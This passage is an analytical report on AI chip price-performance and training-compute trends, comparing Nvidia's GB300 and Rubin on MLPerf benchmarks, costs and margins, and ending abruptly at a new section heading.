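The GB300 still has an advantage after the adjustment for shorter numbers. Its 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second counts as 60,000 trillion bit-operations, while its 8-bit peak of 5,000 trillion counts as only 40,000 trillion. The GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has the same 8-bit peak and costs roughly 12% less, so a developer who works in 8 bits gets less per dollar from the GB300. If the sales-weighted study had rated the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, the final value in its series would have been 1.91 instead of 2.32, and growth between the first and last quarters would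 have been 31% a year, a doubling every 2.6 years, instead of 40%.

### Estimated prices and different margins

Most data-centre chips have no single list price, so Epoch AI used reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders to estimate what buyers paid. The study uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100, so its figures miss later discounts. If customers paid 10% less for a GB300 than the study assumes, they got 11% more performance per dollar. The 90% interval doesn't cover errors of this kind.

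The sales figures are estimates too, because Epoch AI found that chip companies don't disclose them consistently. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and assumed prices, so a wrong price distorts the number of chips more than the amount spent on them. The performance figures are theoretical peaks, not what real programs achieve.

One study of performance per dollar uses different kinds of price for different companies' chips. For Nvidia's, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own use, so the study counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. The comparison therefore favors Google's and Amazon's chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivered 4.4 times as much.

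Nvidia's profit is large enough to explain the difference. NVIDIA reports a gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The relation between price and cost is

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

With a margin of 75%, the price is four times the production cost. If the GB300 sold at production cost, its performance per dollar would be about 9 times that of an H100 at retail, up from 2.3 times and well above the TPU's 5.9. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's margin covers everything it sells, but the TPU's apparent lead doesn't show that Google designs better chips. Google avoids Nvidia's markup by using its own chips, but a company that rents TPUs from Google pays Google's markup.

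Margins can change price-performance without any change in engineering. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve, giving buyers the same gain as 1.7 years of progress at the fitted rate. Such a gain could happen only once, and it looks unlikely while chips are scarce. According to Manufacturing Dive, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects supply to limit sales until at least early 2028.

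### Memory costs and the price of Rubin

The cost of making AI chips increasingly depends on memory. Epoch AI estimates how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components:

| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies, which do the arithmetic | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory | 19% | 15% |
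| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory's share of component costs in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the cost estimates for all four components are wrong in the least favourable way. Component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The arithmetic circuits behind Huang's Law make up only about an eighth of the component cost, so Nvidia can improve them greatly and still have to charge more for the chip.

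How much a chip's price rises when memory gets more expensive depends on who bears the extra cost. If components are a quarter of the chip's price and memory is 63% of the component cost, memory makes up about 16% of the price. If memory then doubled in price, Nvidia could cover the extra cost by raising the chip's price 16%, but it would have to raise it 63% to keep its margin at 75%.

Nvidia and its customers seem likely to share the cost of higher memory prices. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources, reports that prices of servers with Nvidia chips will rise by more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Rubin chips, and vary with the chip generation and the amount of memory. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*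 (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* forecasts a margin of 72.5% for the following financial year and attributes the decline to memory prices.

A 15% price rise reduces performance per dollar by 13%. At growth of 49% a year, that cancels about four months of improvement, so it would slow the trend without reversing it. Rubin's price relative to Blackwell's is a larger unknown. Rubin has 3.3 times the GB300's peak performance at both 4 and 8 bits and arrived a little over a year later. To stay on the fitted trend, it can cost no more than about twice as much as a GB300, or somewhat under $90,000. At 3.3 times the price, it would offer no improvement in performance per dollar.

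Buyers have adopted Rubin quickly. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports the chip family's first sales, which were about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Blackwell had a similar share of chip spending in the last quarter of 2024, when average performance per dollar began to climb steeply. Another jump in performance per dollar in 2027 is therefore quite plausible, provided Rubin's price has not risen enough to cancel most of its performance gain.

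### Why AI services get cheaper faster than chips

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of computing power. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year.

At the rate in the sales-weighted study, better and cheaper chips explain a factor of only about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of nearly 9 for everything else. Hardware therefore accounts for about a sixth of the doublings. This split is approximate, because companies keep using old chips for years after buying new ones. Much of the rest comes from better models and software. For instance, if a new model matches an old one's score with a tenth of the weights, each answer needs roughly a tenth of the computation. AI companies can also lower prices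 by accepting smaller profits.

The rate varies with the task. In an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

These price falls apply to scores that some model has already reached. Developers who want a higher score often have to train a larger model, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. For a training run that needs a set number of operations, the 49% hardware rate is the relevant one. After two years at that rate, the same budget pays for 2.2 times as many operations. A developer who planned with the 13-fold rate would expect 169 times as many and overestimate the affordable run by a factor of about 76.

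## What benchmarks measure on real systems

Specification sheets, and the price trends based on them, use a chip's peak speed, which no real program reaches. Benchmarks measure how fast whole machines train or run a model, so the results also depend on memory, the links between chips and the software. Rubin's peak speed is 3.3 times that of the GB300. In training tests, Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast, while for running AI agents Nvidia reports gains of 10 and 30 times per unit of power. These figures are compatible because each comparison holds different things fixed.

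### How MLPerf Training works

MLPerf Training is a set of timed tasks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it measures how fast systems train models to a target quality. In the main division, every entrant trains the same model on the same data and is timed until the model reaches the target on test data. Chance affects how many steps this takes, so entrants repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest.

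The time depends on five quantities:

time to train = (examples needed × operations per example) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak × utilisation)

A specification sheet lists only peak throughput, while MLPerf training times also reflect utilisation and the number of examples the model needs. Suppose a company switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which doubles the peak, but rounding errors make the model need 20% more examples. The run gets at most 1.67 times faster. If the errors prevent the model from reaching its target quality, the entry doesn't count. This largely settles which number format to use when testing Huang's law, because a shorter format helps only as much as it speeds up training.

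MLPerf doesn't fix the number of GPUs, their price or their power, so only comparisons between systems with the same number of GPUs reveal much about the chips. The tasks are also very short. The task based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 takes about 140 GPU-hours on GB300s, whereas DeepSeek used about 2.7 million GPU-hours on older chips to train the real model.

### Rubin against Blackwell Ultra

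Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Training in version 6.1, in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compares it with the GB300 by pairing entries from MLCommons' results that used the same number of GPUs. Both chips come in racks of 72, called Vera Rubin NVL72 and GB300 NVL72.

| Model | Task | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | Training a language model | 1,024 | 2.0 times |
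| gpt-oss, 20 billion | Training a language model | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Training a language model | 72 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Adapting a finished language model | 72 | 1.5 times |
| FLUX.1 | Training an image generator | 72 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Reinforcement learning, or learning from scored attempts | 64 | 1.4 times |
| DLRMv4 | Training a recommender system | 128 | 1.4 times |

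The geometric mean of the speedups is 1.56. If Rubin arrived about 1.1 years after the GB300, training speed per GPU doubled every 1.7 years, which meets the weak version of Huang's law but not the strong one. The doubling time is 1.1 years for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.3 years for the two tasks at the bottom of the table. A summary on NVIDIA's page lists DeepSeek-V3 training times of 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 minutes on the GB300, so the speedup before rounding was 1.94 times.

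Every gain is well below the 3.3-fold increase in peak speed. Nvidia has also quoted a lower peak for Rubin in 4-bit training, 35,000 trillion operations per second instead of 50,000 trillion. That lower peak is 2.3 times the GB300's, and only DeepSeek-V3's gain came close to that ratio.

Amdahl's law can account for the shortfall. If matrix products run 3.3 times faster on Rubin and nothing else speeds up, the overall speedup is 1.4 times when matrix products take 41% of the running time on the GB300, and 2 times when they take 72%. The real shares are probably lower, because Rubin's faster memory and links also speed up some of the other steps.

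Those links may explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained the most. Its experts sit on different GPUs, which have to exchange tokens, and each Rubin GPU can exchange data within its rack at 3.6 terabytes per second, twice the GB300's rate. But gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 also use experts and gained much less. They ran on 64 GPUs, few enough for one rack, so cluster size may matter too.

The comparison slightly favors the GB300, because Nvidia had more than a year to tune its software for that system. Nvidia has already reported faster unofficial runs on three of the tasks. But if Rubin used 1.56 times as much power as the GB300 in these tests, the average gain per watt would be zero. Nvidia also chose which entries to compare, and no other company had results on all seven tasks. Google (2026) published ten results from the same round, some on its own Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's GPUs.

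### Separating chips, software and cluster size

Record times in MLPerf fall much faster than chips improve, because companies keep entering larger clusters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, was a benchmark in three successive rounds. These are Nvidia's results on the GB200, the Blackwell chip before the GB300:

| Round | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2,496 | 27.3 | 68,100 |
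| November 2025 | 2,560 | 18.8 | 48,100 |
| November 2025 | 5,120 | 10.0 | 51,200 |
| June 2026 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 57,900 |

The record time fell 3.9-fold in a year, twice as fast as the strong version of Huang's law requires. But the last run used 3.3 times as many GPUs as the first, all of the same model, so throughput per GPU rose only 1.2-fold.

The first two rows are a cleaner test of software because the number of GPUs is nearly the same. Nvidia cut the GPU time by a factor of 1.42 in five months. A major change was the switch to training in 4-bit numbers, which the GB200 had supported since its launch. In the June 2026 round, AMD (2026) also introduced a 4-bit training method for both of its language-model tasks.

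Larger clusters also waste more of each chip's time. Going from 5,120 to 8,192 GPUs raised the total GPU time by 13%. The loss is bigger for DeepSeek-V3. Training it took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s in June 2026, according to NVIDIA, and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s in November, so eight times as many GPUs were only about four times as fast. The loss can be slight over a smaller range. Rubin kept about 97% of its efficiency when NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026).

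Nvidia's results on Llama 3.1 405B with equal numbers of GPUs allow a rough split between software and hardware gains over a longer period. In June 2025 the GB200 was 2.2 times as fast as chips from Hopper, the H100's generation. By November 2025 better software had made the GB200 1.42 times faster, and the GB300 was just over four times as fast as Hopper. The GB300 was therefore about 1.3 times as fast as the GB200 with the newer software. Of the roughly two doublings from Hopper to the GB300, software on an unchanged chip, including the switch to 4-bit precision, accounts for about a quarter, and new hardware for the rest.

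Multiplying the fourfold gain by Rubin's 1.56 gives about 6.2 times the H100's training speed per GPU after four years, a doubling every 1.5 years. Using the DeepSeek-V3 result instead of 1.56 gives eight times, a doubling every 1.3 years. Both estimates are close to the 8.4-fold growth in peak 8-bit speed, but far below the 25-fold increase from the H100's 8-bit peak to Rubin's 4-bit peak. Both also combine different tasks, and the Hopper entries used older software.

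A newer chip's training speedup can also exceed the increase in its peak throughput. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that the GB300 was up to 60% faster than the GB200 in June 2026. Its peak throughput is only 50% higher at 4-bit precision and the same at 8-bit. The GB300 also has more memory and faster circuits for computing the exponentials in attention.

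### Utilisation in large training runs

Outside benchmarks, developers can measure progress by the utilisation they achieve. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

utilisation = 6 × weights × tokens ÷ (GPU-seconds × peak)

This formula ignores operations that the model doesn't need, such as repeating a calculation to save memory. Well-tuned training runs typically reach 35% to 50%, and poorly tuned ones may reach only 10% to 20%. In 2024, Meta reported 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, measured against the chips' peak 16-bit throughput.

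A GPU's utilization depends heavily on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million hours of H800 time, and the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. That is 343 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The lower figure is fairer because DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits. Training in 8 bits still made sense, since developers care about useful operations per second, not the percentage of peak.

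New chips can lower utilisation even as they speed up training. If a developer achieves 40% utilisation on the GB300, and Rubin trains 1.56 times as fast with 3.3 times the peak throughput, utilisation on Rubin is 19%. A forecast that multiplied Rubin's peak by the old 40% would overestimate its training throughput about twofold. Better software may later recover some of the lost utilisation, as it did on the GB200.

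### Why a rack can do more than its chips

For inference, the links between GPUs can matter more than the GPUs themselves. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis measurements of B200 GPUs running the language model DeepSeek R1. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130, or 4.4 times as many, in a rack of 72 GPUs connected by fast links. The chips have the same design, though the rack version's higher power limit gives it 11% higher peak performance.

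The reason is mostly memory traffic. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, or 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Splitting them among eight GPUs puts 84 gigabytes on each, which a B200 needs about 10 milliseconds to read. Splitting them among 72 puts 9 gigabytes on each, which takes just over 1 millisecond. With a large batch, users' tokens go to nearly all of the experts, so each GPU has to read most of its share of the weights for every new token. Each GPU in the 72-GPU rack spends much less time reading weights and has more memory left for users' conversations.

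Each expert also gets a larger batch. If every GPU serves the same number of users, the 72-GPU rack sends nine times as many tokens to each expert each time its weights are read. The GPUs have to exchange these tokens twice in every layer that has experts, so the arrangement works only with very fast links. Nvidia could have sped up this kind of inference severalfold without changing the arithmetic units.

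AI agents depend even more on memory, because they keep resending a growing history of their work. In the coding and business tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median history grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A machine that has kept the vectors for earlier tokens needs to process only the new ones. In *AgentX*, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, it can reuse more than 95% of the input (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). If the machine runs out of space and deletes those vectors, it must process up to 20 times as many input tokens, so adding memory can substitute for adding arithmetic units.

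### Response speed against throughput

MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in 2026, sends requests to an AI service through the same kind of interface that customers use. Version 1.0 replays agents' tasks and reports both the total number of tokens per second and the speed each user gets. A useful speed measure includes the wait for the first token. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines it as

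tokens per second per user = output tokens ÷ total time of the request

If the first token takes 2 seconds and the next 400 take 20 milliseconds each, the user sees 50 tokens per second once the text starts, but only about 40 over the whole request.

Nvidia compared Rubin and the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model, and required an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user:

| | GB300 | Rubin |
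|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests in progress | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| 90% of requests get a first token within | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per GPU. The gain per kilowatt was smaller because each Rubin GPU accounted for 2.5 times as much power. Rubin's users also waited longer for the first token.

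These gains far exceed any difference in the chips' specifications, probably mainly because of the speed requirement. The GB300 system handled just one request per GPU, which makes very poor use of the hardware. Nvidia shows only one load for each system, but a simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a machine gives every user one token per step, and each step takes 16 milliseconds to read the weights plus 0.25 milliseconds per user. A new machine is twice as fast at both.

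| Speed each user needs, tokens per second | Old machine | New machine | Gain in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 336 users, 3,360 tokens per second | 736 users, 7,360 tokens per second | 2.2 times |
| 50 | 16 users, 800 tokens per second | 96 users, 4,800 tokens per second | 6 times |
| 60 | 2 users, 120 tokens per second | 69 users, 4,140 tokens per second | 35 times |

On the old machine, going from 16 users to 336 raises total throughput 4.2-fold but cuts each user's speed to a fifth. This is the same tradeoff between latency and throughput that distinguishes CPUs from GPUs, but here the operator can adjust it by changing the number of users.

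The new machine is twice as fast at everything, but its measured gain ranges from 2.2 to 35 times, depending on the speed at which the two machines are compared. At 50 tokens per second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. The old machine spends 16 of them reading weights, which leaves 4 for users. The new machine has 12 left and needs half as much time for each user, so it can serve six times as many. Above 62.5 tokens per second, the old machine can't serve anyone, so the gain becomes infinite. A company can get almost any number it wants by choosing a speed close to the old machine's limit.

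The gains are real, but their size depends on the workload. A customer who needs 50 tokens per second for Kimi K3 would get about 11 times as much output from each kilowatt of Rubin. For someone processing a large batch of documents overnight, the same machines might differ by a factor of only two or three.

NVIDIA reports that, with the same number of requests in progress on both systems, each user's speed was 3 to 5 times as high on Rubin across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. This range is a better guide to how much faster Rubin is, because neither system has to run near its limit to meet a required speed.

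### Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

Nvidia published a larger figure in August 2026. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, and that each token costs as little as one thirty-fifth as much. Nvidia measured this with AgentX's recorded sessions on a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The tenfold and thirtyfold claims both hold the model, the tasks and the amount of power fixed. The tenfold claim also sets a minimum response speed of 50 tokens per second per user. The thirtyfold claim is the largest gap along a curve that covers many speeds, so an operator who needs a different speed from the one at that point would gain less, perhaps much less. Neither claim holds the number of GPUs, their price or the software fixed, so neither measures a single chip's progress.

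Koparkar also reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper on the same model. The factors of 15 and 30 are both maxima and may occur at different response speeds. Their product, a 450-fold rise in efficiency over four years, or a doubling every five and a half months, may therefore not describe any real service.

Outside measurements, however, show that very large gains are possible. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack produced up to 65 times the token output of well-tuned H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. The GB300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times the H100's, and its memory bandwidth is higher by a similar factor. Most of the 65-fold gain must therefore come from the links between GPUs, the software and the response speed chosen for the comparison. Switching to 4-bit numbers multiplied the maximum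 gain by only about 1.5, even though it triples the GB300's peak.

### The Inference Performance Index

Stewart explains that gains in inference can be much larger than raw computing speed suggests. Epoch AI therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. Li used the index to compare growth in agent capacity (4.6 times in a year) with growth in 8-bit computing capacity (2.6 times). The difference between these rates gives a rough estimate of how much better the new chips are at running agents.

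If the world started the year with one unit of each kind of capacity and nobody retired any chips, companies added 1.6 units of 8-bit computing capacity and 3.6 units of agent capacity. The new chips could therefore do about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit speed as the chips already in use. Some of this advantage may come from better memory and links, and some from 4-bit arithmetic if the index gives credit for it.

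The index does not adjust for how well a company runs its chips, and software can matter more than a generation of hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. The 19-fold gain mainly reflects how poorly the first version used the chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software, though more mature, still improved results by up to 1.6 times between two successive rounds of MLPerf's older inference benchmark.

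### When systems improve more than chips

In the same September 2026 round, Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 at inference when both used racks of 72 GPUs. This is much closer to the training gains than to the tenfold and thirtyfold figures for agents, so a new system doesn't always bring a huge improvement in inference.

System-level gains exceed the growth in peak speed when the older machine was limited by something other than arithmetic and the new one eases that limit. Spreading the model's experts over 72 GPUs did this for DeepSeek R1, and requiring fast responses makes the gain look even larger. The next generation can't get the same gain again, because the new rack has already removed the bottleneck. Nvidia could link more than 72 GPUs, but the benefit would shrink as reading the weights took up less of each step.

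Gains fall short of the increase in peak speed when the older machine was already using its arithmetic units well, as is usual in training. Once matrix products run faster, memory traffic and communication take up a larger share of the time, especially in clusters of thousands of GPUs. Rubin's measured speedup of 1.4 to 2 times is therefore a much better guide to how much computing power a new generation adds to large training runs than Rubin's 3.3-fold higher peak speed or its tenfold gain for agents.

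## What records of training runs show

MLPerf's training tasks take minutes, but developers train a leading model for months on tens of thousands of chips. Training compute, the total number of operations in such a run, has grown about fivefold a year among leading language models since 2020. That is about 2.3 doublings a year, so chips that doubled in speed every year, as in the strong version of Huang's law, would account for less than half of them. Faster chips actually contributed less than that, and developers got most of the increase by using more chips and running them for longer.

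### How researchers estimate training compute

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak × utilisation

training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

The six in the second formula is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes two, because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total. The backward pass takes about four more, because it needs twice as many matrix products. The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which adds little computation unless the texts are very long.

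Estimates of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 can be far off. Training used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based only on the 2.66 million GPU-hours of training, assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak, gives 3.8 × 10^24, which is 15% too high. Applying the same 40% to the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the right answer. Counting all 671 billion of the model's weights in the formula would make the estimate 18 times too high.

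For a closed model, the number of chips and the length of the run may also be guesses. Errors in such estimates affect the calculated growth rate less than the figure for any single model. If an estimate at one end of a six-year series is wrong by a factor of two, a growth rate of 5 times a year becomes 4.5 or 5.6.

Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI's database. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the database includes the compute used for fine-tuning as well as initial training, and does not adjust for number format. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one, and some of the growth in training compute comes from the use of shorter number formats.

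Missing compute figures are a bigger problem. The database has 1,102 notable models, but Our World in Data reports that about half, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

### Before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute began to grow faster around 2010. Before then, it doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Afterwards, it doubled about every six months. Researchers had begun to train neural networks on GPUs, and then on many GPUs at once, so they could train larger models without waiting for better chips.

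Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
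| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Language models grew unusually fast at first because they started small. Around 2020 the biggest ones caught up with the largest models of any kind, and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year.

The slowdown among all the largest models after 2018 is less certain. The third row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 researchers used only a small part of the computing power available to them, and that runs above about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

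Epoch AI also tested the trend on known models. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which it released in May 2020. If training compute grew four to five times a year from there, it would reach between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25.

The same test works less well for 2026. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. That is roughly 3,100 times GPT-3's figure, which means compute grew 3.6 times a year. Fivefold growth a year would have produced a run about eight times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. Measured from GPT-4, growth was only about 3 times a year.

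Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 5 times a year. That rate is fitted to leading language models since 2020, so it can differ from the growth of the largest run. But growth in the largest known run may well have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models whose compute outsiders can't estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

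Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that fivefold growth describes the average since 2020 better than the current rate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the company's record of pretraining results. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the article states that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A reply to that post points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

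### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three parts by fitting a separate trend to each. The analysis covers the models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
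| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute for the same group, because many models lack one or more of the figures. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may have added a little. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year in the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because there were too few of them.

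The last row tests Huang's law on the chips that developers used for their largest models. Growth of 1.41 times a year is a doubling every two years, which is right at the limit of the weak version and half the pace of the strong one. The result depends somewhat on the starting date. Starting in 2017 gives a rate of 1.6 times a year, probably because the earlier start includes more of the switch to tensor cores.

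Costs offer a separate check. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows 5 times a year and the cost of training grows 3.5 times. Compute per dollar therefore grows by

5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43 times a year

and its share of the doublings is

log(1.43) ÷ log(5) = 0.22

Higher spending accounts for the other 78%. The rate of 1.43 is close to the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar for AI chips sold since 2023. But the 22% share depends heavily on the cost trend, and would be 32% if costs had grown only threefold a year.

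Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost and power use both doubled about every 13 months. Performance per dollar and per watt therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, which accounts for 30% of the doublings in performance.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown faster than any plausible improvement in chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. This spending covers research and serving customers as well as training.

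### Why better chips still mattered

A longer record gives chips more credit. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024, is one of the best-documented large models. Meta reported 15.6 trillion training tokens, up to 16,384 GPUs and a utilisation of 41% on the full cluster, which is enough for a comparison with AlexNet:

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
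| Training compute, FLOP | 4.7 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 81 million times | 26.3 |
| GPUs | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 times | 13.0 |
| Useful operations per second per GPU | 0.5 trillion | 405 trillion | 820 times | 9.7 |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 66 | 12 times | 3.6 |

The 66 days are calculated from the other figures, assuming that the whole cluster ran throughout. On this comparison, faster GPUs account for 37% of the doublings. Useful speed per GPU doubled every 1.2 years, which easily meets the weak version of Huang's law and comes close to the strong one. These speeds come from real training runs, so they also reflect better software, tensor cores and the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

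An H100 also cost about 60 times as much as one of the gaming cards used to train AlexNet, so useful speed per dollar spent on GPUs rose only about 14-fold. This comparison, like the one with the DGX-2, is harsh because it sets a data-centre product against a gaming card.

Better chips also lowered the cost of training. At 1.43 times a year, compute per dollar grows 8.5-fold in six years. Without that improvement, a developer in 2026 would have had to spend 8.5 times as much for the same run or, on the same budget, settle for one 8.5 times smaller. The smaller run would be about 16 months behind on a trend of fivefold growth a year. The improvement in chips therefore looks essential when measured in spending but fairly minor when measured in time.

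The split into shares also treats spending and chip speed as independent, which they probably aren't. Companies spent more on training because larger models turned out to be useful. If each model had cost several times as much, they might have stopped sooner, but it is impossible to say how much less they would have spent.

Buying more slow chips can't easily make up for a lack of fast ones, because very large clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be interrupted every half hour. Matching that cluster's peak throughput would take about 317,000 A100s, and a cluster that size would be interrupted every ten minutes.

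### The same run on different processors

Consider a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 396 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second. It would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) = 1.26 × 10^12 seconds

which is 40,000 years. The table compares other processors, and assumes that 100,000 of them would work together without any loss.

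| Processor | Useful operations per second | Time on one | Time on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU thread at 3.2 gigahertz, one operation per cycle | 3.2 billion | 5 billion years | 50,000 years |
| Four-core Core i7-960, 2009 | 94 billion | 170 million years | 1,700 years |
| 64-core server CPU | 4.1 trillion | 3.9 million years | 39 years |
| H100 | 396 trillion | 40,000 years | 4.8 months |
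| Rubin | 2,460 trillion | 6,500 years | 24 days |

The Core i7's speed comes from Intel engineers' measurements of matrix multiplication. The server CPU is a hypothetical 2.5-gigahertz chip, also at 40% utilisation, whose cores each do up to 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers. A CPU with matrix units would be considerably faster, because those units do the same kind of arithmetic as tensor cores. The figure for Rubin is the H100's speed multiplied by 6.2, the gain in training speed per GPU implied by the MLPerf results.

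The run would take slightly longer on one thread than the Earth has existed. One H100 is about 124,000 times as fast as the thread, but would still take 40,000 years to complete the run. Single-thread speed would take about 136 years to reach that of today's H100 if it kept growing at 9% a year.

Training GPT-6 Astra required an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take 75,000 years on one H100 or nine months on 100,000 of them, so OpenAI probably used newer chips, a larger cluster or both.

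### How developers join the chips

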